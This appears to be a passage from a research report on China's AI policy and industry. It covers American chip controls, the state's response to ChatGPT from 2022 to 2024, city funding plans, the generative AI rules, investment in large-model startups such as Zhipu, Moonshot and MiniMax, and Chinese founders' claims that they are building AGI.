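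The safety community's public case for controls became more explicit later. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argued that chip controls could determine whether only the United States or also China would have AI smarter than almost all humans by about 2027. His argument was public, so Chinese officials could read it. By then the main controls were over two years old, and DeepSeek had trained its models despite them.

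American policy was moving in this direction before any of these appointments. The first Trump administration cut off Huawei, pressed the Dutch to withhold ASML's best machines from China, and put SMIC on the Entity List. Its officials distrusted China without needing AI safety arguments. The CSET researchers seem to have contributed detailed knowledge of the supply chain, and perhaps the decision to target the chips that commercial laboratories use to train AI. Even without them, Washington would very likely have restricted chips for Chinese supercomputers and weapons designers. A limit on AI chips for all of China might have come a year or two later, perhaps after ChatGPT gave officials a reason to impose it.

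## The state's response to ChatGPT, 2022 to 2024

On 28 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Politburo told officials to attach importance to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or general-purpose AI. If the Politburo meant AGI, China's leaders had taken up human-level AI almost three years before the 2026 five-year plan. Otherwise, they had only recognized that chatbots were useful.

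### AGI or general-purpose AI

In an interview with Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET argued that the Chinese term should be translated as "AGI". They credit the Chinese term to the researcher Pei Wang, who proposed it for the idea that his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularising in English as AGI. Their team has studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found that writers use the two terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

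This is persuasive for scientific papers but less so for officials, who also use *tongyong*, the word for "general", for ordinary software, as the drafters of the 2017 plan did. If the terms are interchangeable, the English one may also have taken on a looser meaning, along with the Chinese. *Beijing, Shanghai, and Shenzhen Bring Out Policies to Support AI Sector* (Jin, 2023) gave "the rapid development of artificial general intelligence" as the background to the cities' policies, though nobody had yet built any in the strict sense. On the day of the Politburo meeting, the broker Zheshang Securities defined the phrase as machines that think like people, then pointed investors to smart cars, home appliances and care for the elderly.

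Translators also disagree on how to render the Politburo's phrase, even within state-run media. Xinhua's *Chinese leadership analyzes economic situation, work* (2023) uses "artificial general intelligence", while Global Times' *Key meeting affirms China's better-than-expected economic recovery, identifies weak links* (2023) has "universal artificial intelligence". CSET is divided too. The phrase appears in the title of a policy that Beijing's city government issued in May 2023, and CSET's own translators rendered it as "General Purpose Artificial Intelligence" in their version of the Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform's *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+" (2024-2025)* (2024).

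The choice of translation changes the meaning of that May 2023 policy. The English version from the Beijing Municipal Government (2023) reads: "Beijing shall explore the practical application of AGI technologies in medicine and healthcare." Taken literally, this means the city was preparing to put machines with the full abilities of a doctor into its hospitals. If "AGI" is replaced with "general-purpose AI", the sentence refers to language models that direct patients to the right clinic and help with diagnosis, which is what the rest of the passage describes. The same change in meaning applies to the sentences on finance and government services.

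But the policy also calls for theoretical foundations for AGI, and for research on general agents, robots and brain-inspired systems. In those passages, "AGI" is the better translation. Beijing's officials used one phrase for both a product and a research goal, possibly because they thought the product would grow into the goal. The Economic Daily, a state newspaper, came close to this view when it defined the term as AI with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", according to Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*. That definition describes more than a chatbot but doesn't require human-level ability.

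### General AI in Beijing before ChatGPT

Two state-backed institutes in Beijing were already working on large models and general AI when ChatGPT was released. The science ministry and the city government had supported one of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, since its founding in 2018. In June 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, the academy released Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Wu Dao used only some of its parameters at a time, so this comparison overstates the difference between the two models.

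The stated purpose of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence is AGI. According to the institute's brochure, Zhu Songchun, a computer vision specialist, left the University of California, Los Angeles, to found it in September 2020, and set up classes in general AI at Peking and Tsinghua universities the following year. In 2023 the institute and Peking University opened a state key laboratory for "cross-media" general AI. The name combines Zhu's goal of general AI with "cross-media", one of the five research directions in the 2017 plan. The institute's best-known product is Tongtong, a simulated small girl introduced in 2024. Global Times reported Zhu as saying that Tongtong had the complete value system of a three- or four-year-old and would one day pour tea. Beijing's city government mentioned Tongtong in its work report for 2024.

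The phrase was also in official use. Irene and Westgarth note in *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance* that Beijing's government began funding an "AGI Innovation Park" in 2021. In 2019, the newspaper of China's top prosecutors ran an opinion piece on criminal responsibility for "AGI robots".

Chinese officials, at least those in the capital, therefore knew of AGI before ChatGPT, but ChatGPT made it seem more likely. Zhu said in March 2023 that many Chinese experts had thought AGI unreachable only six months earlier.

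### The first responses

In December 2022 the Party's annual economic conference called for faster development and wider use of frontier technologies such as AI, according to a report the next summer by the news site Huanqiu. ChatGPT had been out for only about two weeks, so the conference was probably restating existing policy. Beijing's city government gave the first clear response on 13 February 2023, when it published a white paper promising to help leading local companies build models that could match ChatGPT, according to Caixin's *Beijing Government Pledges Support for Homegrown Answer to ChatGPT* (2023).

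Beijing's municipal economic officials used ChatGPT as their benchmark within eleven weeks of its release, whereas nobody had mentioned AlphaGo at the launch of the 2017 plan. The evidence that ChatGPT was a trigger for state attention to AI is much stronger than the evidence that the AlphaGo match was.

ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’* collected delegates' proposals from the March meetings of the legislature and the advisory assembly. Zhu, a member of the advisory assembly, compared the influence of AGI to that of an atomic bomb in information technology. He wanted the state to treat it as a new "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the programme that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, wanted a Chinese version of the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI. Liu Qingfeng of iFlytek asked for a public computing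 platform built on Chinese hardware. Delegates who brought up dangers talked about hackers, leaked personal data and copyright.

### The Politburo's sentence

The Politburo met under Xi on 28 April 2023 to discuss the economy. In Heide's translation, the published summary says that "importance should be attached to the development of general artificial intelligence". The same sentence also calls for an innovation ecosystem and for attention to preventing risks. No earlier summary of a Politburo meeting had mentioned general AI.

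The sentence on general AI follows a passage on electric cars, charging stations and the power grid, in a part of the readout about modernising industry. This makes the term more likely to mean general-purpose AI than AGI, since the Politburo was listing sources of growth for a recovery that it described as weak. Jiang and Feng, reporting for the South China Morning Post, instead read the sentence as the leaders publicly expressing worries about a more powerful kind of AI. The phrase "remaining on high alert against risks" in China Daily's *Xi presides over meeting on economic work* (2023) encourages their reading, but the Chinese wording is milder, and the same readout also warns about risks in housing and local government debt. The readout does not explain what the risks of general AI are.

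Xi spoke about AI again a week later. Che Pan reports in *Chinese leader Xi Jinping urges country to seize opportunities in artificial intelligence* that Xi linked AI to building a modern industrial system.

### What the cities did

Beijing's city government followed on 30 May with two documents, a set of 21 measures on general AI and a plan for the AI industry to 2025. The city's Science & Technology Commission seems to have circulated a draft of the industry plan in April, so the city was probably working on it before the Politburo met.

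Most of the measures address shortages. Heide writes that one of the city's documents describes the need for computing power as "urgent", which he attributes partly to American chip controls. The city planned to pool and subsidise computing from Alibaba's cloud business and a supercomputing centre, offer it first to teams building large models in the city, and borrow capacity from neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. It also recruited nine organisations to supply training data. It wanted independent groups to test models and researchers to study how to make models follow human intentions. Global Times reported that the industry plan aimed for self-sufficiency in computing chips by 2025.

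| City | Date | Money or target |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | May 2023 | Core AI industry of 300 billion yuan ($42 billion) by 2025, growing 10 per cent a year |
| Shenzhen | May 2023 | Group of AI funds worth 100 billion yuan |
| Shanghai | Mid-2023 | Interest subsidy of up to 1.5 percentage points for AI projects, extended to 2027 |
| Beijing | July 2024 | Up to 50 million yuan each for major projects that apply large models |

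Shenzhen's figure is the largest sum of actual funding here, though such totals usually include private money that a city only hopes to attract. Beijing's 10 per cent target implies steady industrial growth. The city would probably have forecast more if it had expected machines to match people within a few years.

Shanghai added measures for large models in October. In its covering notice, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization says one aim is to foster an innovation ecosystem for general AI, which combines the two halves of the Politburo's wording from April. The close match suggests that the Politburo's sentence shaped what cities wrote. The measures include rewards for competitive models, support for basic theory of general AI, and research on models for city management.

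### The rules on generative AI

The first national act came before the Politburo meeting, on 11 April, when the internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Singer and Sheehan consider the draft a continuation of the regulator's strict approach to recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The draft required companies to guarantee that training data was true and accurate, which is impossible for anyone who trains a model on much of the internet.

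Seven agencies signed the final version on 10 July, and it took effect on 15 August.

| Subject | Draft of April 2023 | Final rules of July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI not offered to the public | No stated exemption | Exempt |
| Training data | Companies must guarantee truth and accuracy | Companies must take effective steps to improve them |
| Users' real identities | Companies must check them | Dropped |
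| Profiling of users | Restricted | Restriction dropped |
| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months | Correct the model, with no deadline |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan for some breaches | No new fines; existing laws apply |

The regulators also added a promise to give "equal importance to development and security", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *China Issues Generative AI Regulations* (2023) translates it. But output still had to uphold "core socialist values", and companies whose services could sway public opinion still had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

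The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) describes the three months between the versions as unusually quick. Singer and Sheehan attribute the changes to scholars, who held roundtables and published suggested amendments, and to technology companies. Baidu had opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users in March and lobbied quietly. The Politburo's call for an innovation ecosystem, 17 days after the draft, must have helped the critics, as must the weak economy. Youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent that June. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan expressed the new mood in an article titled "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

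Singer and Sheehan suggest another reason for the softer line. A chatbot gives each answer to one person, so an answer that breaks the censors' rules does less harm to the Party than a post that millions share. Companies registered 64 generative AI services with the regulator in 2023 and 238 in 2024. The government also put off a general law on AI.

### AI Plus and the legislature of 2024

In March 2024 Premier Li Qiang launched an "AI Plus" initiative in his annual work report. Like Internet Plus, after which it was named, the initiative was meant to spread a technology through existing industries. Li gave almost no details, so Xu and Castro (2024), in *What's Next After the Two Sessions for AI in China*, looked for clues in delegates' proposals. The State Council did not set targets until August 2025. Singer and Sheehan call AI Plus a "policy meme", a rallying cry that lets others raise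 money for whatever they think it covers.

Beijing's version, finished that July, calls for three to five advanced foundation models, 100 models for particular industries and 1,000 "success stories". The applications include lesson planning, censorship and forecasting power cuts.

Delegates in 2024 mostly took up the premier's theme. Yu's *Two Sessions on AI* found that most of them saw AGI as a distant goal with little bearing on the economy, though some had called for an AGI moonshot the year before. Zhou Hongyi, who in 2023 had wanted a Chinese Microsoft and OpenAI, now said that China needed more time to catch up in basic models and should concentrate on applications. Liu Qingfeng was the exception, calling AGI a must-win in the rivalry with the United States and asking for state investment in algorithms and computing. His company, iFlytek, would have benefited from that investment, as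 it was developing its own model, which he predicted would match GPT-4 within six months.

The change was probably smaller than it sounds. Zhu, who had made the clearest demand for a moonshot in 2023, was still promoting AGI in 2024, but he now pitched it as a household helper rather than comparing it to the atomic bomb. He also called it a typical example of "new quality productive forces", according to CGTN (2024). This was Xi's new slogan for growth through advanced technology, and the premier had made it the government's first task for the year. Zhu was fitting his project to a problem that the leadership had already set, much as Robin Li had done with the China Brain in 2015.

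Delegates have an incentive to repeat the official line, so their coolness towards AGI is better evidence of that line than of their private expectations. Some were also discouraged. South China Morning Post's *China’s top advisory body told AI gap with US is widening* (2024) quotes Zeng Yi, the head of a state electronics company, as saying the gap with the United States was "still huge".

The Party's Central Committee held a plenum, or full meeting, in July 2024 to set economic policy for the coming years. Its long decision lists AI as one of eight strategic industries, along with aerospace and new materials. It calls for better ways to develop and manage generative AI and for a system to supervise AI safety. It doesn't mention general AI.

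### Faster than 2017, but without a plan

The State Council took sixteen months to issue a national AI plan after AlphaGo's win in Seoul. After ChatGPT's release, draft rules for generative AI appeared in four and a half months, a Politburo statement on AI in five, and the final rules in less than eight. Officials could move faster because the internet regulator already had a system for registering algorithms, and the 2017 plan, which ran for another seven years, already justified spending on AI.

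The response was also less substantial. The 2017 plan had targets, research topics and an office in charge of them, while the Politburo's 2023 sentence had none of these. Neither the rules nor the launch of AI Plus came with a budget, so most of the publicly announced money for AI was local. The Politburo also held no study session on AI between 2018 and April 2025, according to CSET's introduction to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). A session would have been easy to hold, so its absence suggests that ChatGPT had not convinced the leaders that AI would decide the country's future.

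AI had been a national priority, the second level of recognition, since 2017. ChatGPT drew the state's attention to large models as a technology in their own right. Heide saw the policies of 2023 as a clear shift towards the kind of AI that OpenAI and DeepMind were building, and the documents support that reading.

Beijing's city government had reached the third level, general AI as a stated research aim, while the national government had reached it at most partly. The city openly funded AGI research. The Politburo used the ambiguous phrase once, in a list of industries, and the premier and the plenum then left it out of the two main policy texts of 2024. Rinehart (2025) concludes in *China’s AI Strategy* that China chose adoption over AGI. That is roughly right for these two years, though he relies partly on Yu's account of the delegates, who don't make policy.

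There is no public sign that the state reached the fourth level, seeing AGI as a near and decisive prize. A government that held this view would probably have pooled the country's scarce chips in one project, as some people were urging. At the 2024 session, Zhang Yunquan, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wanted the state to coordinate computing power in the style of "Two Bombs, One Satellite". Later that month, an audience member at a Beijing panel asked whether China could pool its computing power for a breakthrough in AI. Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, said that this might have been possible under the planned economy but would now be very difficult (Bit Wise, 2024, *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?*).

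## Investment in Chinese large-model startups, 2023 and 2024

China's central government announced little new money for large models in the two years after ChatGPT, but other investors put several billion dollars into startups training them. Six startups got most of the attention. If the investors acted on their own judgement, China had a source of interest in advanced AI that did not depend on officials or Western warnings.

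| Company | Founded | Main rounds, 2023 and 2024 | Valuation by end of 2024 | Main backers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | June 2019 | About 5.5 billion yuan ($770 million) over several rounds | About 22 billion yuan ($3 billion) | Meituan, Ant Group, Tencent, Legend Capital, Qiming, local governments |
| MiniMax | 2021 | $307 million agreed in 2023; $778 million in 2024 | $3.1 billion | Alibaba, miHoYo, Tencent, IDG, HongShan |
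| Moonshot | Spring 2023 | $1 billion in February 2024; $300 million in mid-2024 | $3.3 billion | Alibaba, HongShan, Monolith, Meituan |
| Baichuan | April 2023 | 5 billion yuan ($690 million) by July 2024 | Over 20 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) | Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi, city funds |
| StepFun | April 2023 | Several hundred million dollars in December 2024 | Undisclosed | Shanghai state funds, Tencent, Qiming |
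| 01.AI | March 2023 | Mostly undisclosed | $1 billion | Sinovation, Alibaba |

The figures for Zhipu and MiniMax are the most reliable, because both companies had to disclose their fundraising before they listed in Hong Kong. Most of the other figures come from news reports citing unnamed insiders. The Wire China cites 01.AI's founder, Kai-Fu Lee, as the source for the company's billion-dollar valuation. Lee's venture firm, Sinovation, was one of the company's backers.

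### Before and after ChatGPT

A few investors backed large-model startups before ChatGPT's release. MiniMax, started by veterans of the computer-vision company SenseTime, raised $31 million in December 2021 and $50 million the following spring. miHoYo, which makes the video game Genshin Impact, was an early backer and later became a customer. Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University and released a model with ten billion parameters in September 2021. A few months later, the venture firms Legend Capital and Qiming agreed to buy 208 million yuan (about $30 million) of its shares.

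MiniMax raised only $81 million before ChatGPT, then about $1.08 billion, thirteen times as much, in rounds agreed during 2023 and 2024. Zhipu's share price rose slowly at first. In mid-2023 the food-delivery company Meituan paid 22 per cent more per share than investors had in early 2022. By December 2024, new investors were paying three and a half times Meituan's price.

Some Chinese investors saw promise in large models before ChatGPT was released, although OpenAI's GPT-3 had already impressed specialists in 2020. Large investments came only after ChatGPT, and much of the money came from companies that wanted to copy an American deal.

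### Alibaba's investment in Moonshot

Yang Zhilin, who had done research at Google and Meta, founded Moonshot in spring 2023. Pandaily's *Alibaba Reveals Investment Details in Moonshot AI* describes its first product, the chatbot Kimi, which launched that October and could take in up to 200,000 Chinese characters at once, enough for a long legal contract. Moonshot's first investors valued it at $300 million, according to Gulf News.

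In February 2024 Alibaba led a $1 billion funding round that valued Moonshot at about $2.5 billion. Business Post's *Alibaba joins AI arms race in leading $1 billion Moonshot funding round* names Monolith, an existing backer, as the other lead investor. Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2024) says Alibaba invested about $0.8 billion for roughly 36 per cent of Moonshot. Those figures imply a valuation of about $2.2 billion, a little below the reported one, possibly because Alibaba bought some of its shares earlier at a lower price.

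Just under half of the $0.8 billion consisted of credits for Alibaba's cloud computing service, according to two people familiar with the deal cited in a Financial Times report of May 2024, reposted by Futu as *Alibaba leverages cloud business to become a leading AI investor in China*. Moonshot would have received little more than $400 million from Alibaba to spend elsewhere. In similar deals, Microsoft and Amazon gave American laboratories cash that the laboratories agreed to spend on their investor's servers, whereas Alibaba kept the money for the credits in an escrow account and could count it as revenue.

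The arrangement gave Moonshot access to the large numbers of linked chips it needed, which export controls had made scarce. "Providing compute is actually more valuable than cash," one Chinese AI scientist told the newspaper. Alibaba had stocked up on Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips before the United States restricted them, and wanted to earn money from them before newer chips made them less valuable. By paying in credits, it used chips it already owned to acquire a stake in a promising company and increase sales at its cloud business, which had been growing slowly.

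Alibaba also had political reasons to invest, because AI was one field in which a large internet company could expand without annoying the government. The company had been through a long regulatory crackdown, and its new leaders needed a source of growth. On 5 March 2024 the internet regulator published a column by Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu. Zhang (2024), in *Alibaba joins Silicon Valley peers like Microsoft in placing big bets*, calls this a rare public endorsement. In the column, Wu supported Beijing's efforts to take the lead in AI and echoed Xi's slogan of "new productive forces".

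### Internet companies, venture funds and governments

Internet companies paid for much of the early boom. By May 2024 Alibaba had stakes in Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. The social media company Xiaohongshu offered to promote startups' products on its platform in exchange for shares. Foreign investors such as SoftBank and Tiger Global had competed with the internet companies for deals in the previous AI boom, which peaked between 2017 and 2019, but they were absent from this one. Futu attributes their absence to worsening US-China relations and a slump in Chinese venture capital.

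Local governments became more important investors during 2024, and Zhipu is the best-documented case. Meituan provided 300 million yuan (73 per cent) of the 410 million that Zhipu raised in the summer of 2023. In the rounds that Zhipu completed in December 2024, 91 per cent of the money came from three funds that local governments controlled or mostly paid for. Two belonged to Beijing's Haidian and Daxing districts, and state companies in Tianjin's Wuqing district owned two-thirds of the other.

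Those districts probably wanted offices and jobs more than general AI. The Tianjin fund invested 950 million yuan, and two months earlier Zhipu had set up a Tianjin subsidiary with the same amount of registered capital. The Daxing fund invested 300 million yuan, which was also the registered capital of a new Zhipu subsidiary in Beijing. Chinese local funds often require a company to do business in the district that invests, and the matching sums suggest that these funds did too.

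City governments also invested in the other startups. Funds from Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen joined Baichuan's 2024 round, and Shanghai state investors were prominent in StepFun's. National money was scarcer before the large state funds of 2025, but one fund that bought Zhipu shares in 2024 got 98 per cent of its capital from the national social security fund.

Some privately managed venture funds raised part of their money from government bodies, so taxpayers shared the risk of their investments. The city government of Kunshan supplied 30 per cent of one of the Qiming funds that invested in Zhipu. The Wire China reports that many of the investors in Kai-Fu Lee's Sinovation are government bodies, including the finance bureau of Xiamen, which put in about $68 million.

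Gulf investors had a small role. Prosperity7, a venture fund of the Saudi oil company Aramco, bought 213 million yuan (about $30 million) of Zhipu's shares in 2024 and ended up with a stake of just over 1 per cent. The investment attracted attention because few other foreigners were buying.

### American limits and the fall in venture capital

In August 2023 President Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI. The Treasury's final rule took effect on 2 January 2025. It bans Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop AI for military use or mass surveillance, or that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model. Americans who invest in companies with less powerful models may only have to report the investment to the Treasury.

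The rule was therefore not in force during the boom of 2023 and 2024, but investors could anticipate it. The venture firm Sequoia announced in June 2023, two months before Biden's order, that it would split off its Chinese business, which became HongShan. American pension funds and universities had supplied much of the money in Chinese venture funds, and many had already become wary of China.

Chinese venture capital was also shrinking for domestic reasons. The crackdown on internet companies had frightened investors, the economy was weak, and from August 2023 Chinese regulators slowed stock market listings, the usual way for venture funds to get their money back. It is hard to say how much of the fall the United States caused.

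Stanford University's AI Index tracks private investment in AI companies in both countries:

| Year | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $67.2 billion | $7.76 billion | 8.7 to 1 |
| 2024 | $109.1 billion | $9.3 billion | 11.7 to 1 |

Chinese private investment in AI fell by 44 per cent in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT, while American investment rose by 22 per cent, according to the 2024 edition of the index. The index does not count what Google or Alibaba spend on their own models, and it may miss some Chinese state support, but the gap between the two countries is still very large. In 2017, Chinese startups had received nearly half of the world's AI funding, according to the research firm CB Insights.

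Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and Baichuan together raised roughly $4 billion in 2023 and 2024, nearly a quarter of the index's Chinese total. Investment in large models boomed while China's overall AI investment slumped, as investors moved their money from face recognition and driverless cars to chatbots.

### What the investors were betting on

Investors gave several reasons for backing these companies. Alibaba wanted to repeat Microsoft's success with OpenAI and to sell more cloud computing. Others hoped the companies would produce popular applications, and several founders were promising AGI. A price war in May 2024 helps show which reasons mattered most.

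DeepSeek started the price war on 6 May, when it released its V2 model and charged developers 1 yuan per million tokens of input (a token is a word or part of a word). Within a week Zhipu cut the price of one of its models from 5 yuan to 1 yuan, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, followed at 0.8 yuan. On 21 May Alibaba cut the input price of one model from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan. Baidu made two of its models free a few hours later.

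Alibaba was now undercutting startups in which it held large stakes. An investor who expected one of them to become China's OpenAI would probably not have wanted to destroy its income. The price cuts make more sense for a company that earned its money from the cloud, because cheap models attract customers who then pay for storage and computing. But the cuts are weaker evidence of Alibaba's motives than they seem, because ByteDance had cut its prices first and Alibaba could not easily keep its old ones.

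Despite the price war, Moonshot and Baichuan both raised money that summer at higher valuations. Many investors were apparently willing to accept years of losses, which is consistent with a bet that the industry would become large. In 2024 Zhipu lost about $408 million on revenue of $43 million, and MiniMax lost $465 million on revenue of $31 million. Some of those losses were accounting charges on the investors' own shares.

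Two of the six companies then gave up the most expensive part of the work, training very large models. 01.AI stopped around the start of 2025, when Lee argued that only the biggest companies could afford it, and set up a joint laboratory with Alibaba to build models for businesses. Baichuan turned to medicine. If their backers had thought that AGI was close and would be worth almost any price, they would probably have fought to keep both companies training such models.

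Investors were also cautious in their contracts, which protected them against ordinary business failure. Zhipu's and MiniMax's investors had redemption rights, which let them demand their money back if, for example, a company failed to list in time. Alibaba bought preferred stock in Moonshot, whose holders are usually paid before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold or closed. Such terms are common in venture capital, so they do not show unusual doubt about AI.

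In a staged debate on whether China was racing towards AGI, ChinaTalk reports that the prominent investor Allen Zhu had dismissed believers in AGI as "delusional" and saw no point in dealing with Chinese generative AI startups. The sceptic in the debate argues that nobody in China was paying for giant clusters of chips and that the real shortage was of belief in AGI. This slightly overstates the case, because export controls limited what money could buy and most Chinese funds could not have invested on Microsoft's scale. Investment was low because investors lacked conviction or means, and probably both.

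By 2024, Chinese investors had recognised large models as an important new industry, but few acted as if AGI were near and would give its builders a decisive advantage. The reasons they gave for investing were OpenAI's success, cloud sales and growth, not warnings about dangerous AI. There is no sign that the safety community's arguments reached them, except perhaps indirectly through OpenAI.

### DeepSeek and the boom of 2026

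DeepSeek does not fit this pattern because outside investors did not fund it. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, financed it with profits from High-Flyer, his hedge fund, which used AI to trade shares. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the United States restricted them. Liang complained that venture investors wanted quick returns and hesitated to support real innovation. Because he did not need their money, he did not have to show revenue or partner with a cloud company.

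Chinese venture capital had therefore not funded DeepSeek, the startup that did most to change the world's opinion of Chinese AI in January 2025. DeepSeek is evidence of Liang's conviction, not that of investors as a group, who changed their minds afterwards. Zhu said in February 2025 that DeepSeek was "almost making me believe in AGI".

Zhipu and MiniMax went public in Hong Kong on 8 and 9 January 2026. Zhipu's offer valued it at HK$51.8 billion ($6.7 billion), according to Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). MiniMax raised HK$4.8 billion (Davis Polk, *MiniMax Group HK$4.8 billion IPO*). Alibaba was still one of MiniMax's largest shareholders before the listing, with 13.7 per cent, according to Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public*.

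Zhipu, which the United States had put on its Entity List a year earlier, excluded Americans from its share offering. It cited the Treasury's investment rule in a notice under its registered name, Knowledge Atlas Technology. MiniMax used an exemption in American securities law to sell to large American institutions. The Treasury's rule exempts some purchases of publicly traded shares, so listing can give a company access to American money that the rule blocks while it is private.

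Wu and Singh, in *China's Zhipu AI plans to apply for Shanghai's Sci-Tech Board listing*, reported in mid-2026 that Zhipu's shares had risen to more than ten times their offer price, valuing the company at $83 billion. The reported valuation of Moonshot, which stayed private, rose from $4.3 billion in December 2025 to $35 billion in July 2026, according to Sacra, a private-company research firm. Moonshot raised $3.5 billion in the July round, nearly half the investment the AI Index recorded for all Chinese AI companies in 2023.

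AGI had by then become part of the sales pitch. In its results for 2025, Zhipu gave shareholders the formula "AGI Commercial Value = Upper Bound of Intelligence × Token Consumption Scale" (Knowledge Atlas), meaning that it expected to make money by building smarter models and selling more of their output. Shareholders could accept that and pay a high price for the shares without believing that machines would soon match people at everything. Those who bought in 2026 had also seen DeepSeek's success and much better models, so their enthusiasm is a poor guide to what investors believed in 2023 and 2024.

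## Chinese founders who say they are building AGI

While most Chinese investors were backing chatbots and cloud sales, a few founders said they wanted to build AGI. A company has an AGI mission if it says its aim is general intelligence, whatever it sells in the meantime. Many more companies used the term "AGI" only to sell products. If some founders meant what they said, then there were people in China outside the government who believed in AGI and could have passed that belief on to officials.

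### What the founders said

Liang Wenfeng stated the goal most bluntly. In April 2023 his hedge fund, High-Flyer, announced that it would "explore the essence of AGI", as Fortune (2025) reports, and it set up DeepSeek a month later. In an interview that May, published as *The Madness of High-Flyer*, Yu (2023) asked him whether he planned a model for finance. "We're going to do AGI," he replied. He suspected that human thought is essentially a language process, and that human-like AI might therefore emerge from language models. He said his motive was curiosity and admitted that he probably couldn't find a commercial reason.

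In July 2024 Liang told the same interviewer "our destination is AGI", as translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He guessed it might take two, five or ten years. He also argued, on patriotic grounds, that Chinese companies had spent thirty years making money from other people's inventions and should now contribute some of their own.

Two years later, what looked like a transcript of Liang's four-hour meeting with investors spread online. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026) translates part of it and warns that he has not confirmed the recording. If it is genuine, Liang now expects AGI to arrive gradually, with no critical point, though progress may speed up as AI helps with the research. He wanted each new model to be useful to DeepSeek's own staff first, so they could build the next one faster. Fan and Li (2026) had separately reported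 for Bloomberg, in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, that he promised investors to keep pursuing AGI.

Moonshot's Yang Zhilin gave two long interviews in early 2024, both translated in *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO, Yang Zhilin*. He called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years" and expected "some degree of AGI" within three years, by which he meant AI that could do many of the things people were then doing, perhaps better. By that loose definition he wasn't far off. At a Beijing summit in January 2026, a moderator said that AI agents did one or two days of human work in a few hours. In ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*, Yang estimated that full AGI would cost tens of billions of dollars. He thought it would be as ordinary as electricity in 50 years.

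Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who founded Zhipu, has used the strongest language. ChinaTalk quotes him saying his company did research "around superintelligence and superalignment". But in *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), ChinaTalk's translation of talks at the January summit, he uses "superintelligence" in a modest sense that chess programs met decades ago. He said computers could combine vast storage, complex programs and fast search, and so perhaps exceed people in certain areas.

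Yan Junjie of MiniMax compared the road to AGI to the Long March, the Communist army's year-long retreat in the 1930s. In a July 2025 speech (MiniMax, 2025), he said that AGI would become a reality and must "serve the many, not the few", but gave no date. Jiang Daxin, who left Microsoft to found StepFun, has set out a route to AGI that goes from language models to models that also handle images and sound, and then to models of the physical world.

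In February 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, called AGI his company's ultimate goal and defined it as AI able to perform more than 80 per cent of human capabilities. He said AGI would create the world's largest industry because wages make up half of world GDP. That September he gave a speech about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025) summarises him as saying that the goal of AGI is to free people from 80 per cent of routine work, which is an easier standard than his February definition. *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025) describes the speech as the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence. Wu also predicted that only five or six cloud platforms would dominate the world market, and Alibaba hopes to own one of them.

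Other company heads were doubtful. Robin Li of Baidu said that the most powerful AI was still far from AGI and that nobody yet knew how to get there.

### Words and conduct

After ChatGPT came out, talking about AGI helped founders attract money and recruits, so what they spent before then is better evidence of their intentions. High-Flyer spent about 200 million yuan on a computer with 1,100 graphics processors and, from 2021, a billion yuan on another that held its 10,000 Nvidia chips. Liang told Yu that trading alone would have needed only a few cards. He had an interest in saying so, and the fund surely used some of this computing power to trade. Fortune adds that regulators were pressing High-Flyer, which gave it a reason to seek a new business. That pressure could explain the 2023 announcement, but it hardly explains why Liang had bought so many chips two years earlier.

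DeepSeek then spent its money on research that other Chinese startups mostly avoided. Many of those startups built products on the published design of Meta's Llama models. DeepSeek's researchers worked for months on a new way for a model to keep track of earlier text, then published it. The method cut the memory needed for this to between 5 and 13 per cent of the usual amount. The company had no consumer application at the time.

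By 2026 DeepSeek was behaving more like an ordinary company. In June it raised 50 billion yuan in its first round with outside investors, 20 billion of it from Liang himself, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026). In the unconfirmed transcript, he hopes for a few hundred million dollars of revenue from business customers that year, and says selling access to DeepSeek's models could support a listed company even if technical progress stopped. This is a fallback, and Liang probably still believes in the original plan to build AGI, since he put in so much of the money himself.

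MiniMax also set out to build AGI before ChatGPT was released. It registered in December 2021, when Chinese AI circles greeted the plan with disbelief, according to Turing Post. Since then it has mostly operated like a consumer software company. Its users made over 300 million videos with its Hailuo model in the first half of 2025, and more than 70 per cent of its revenue comes from abroad.

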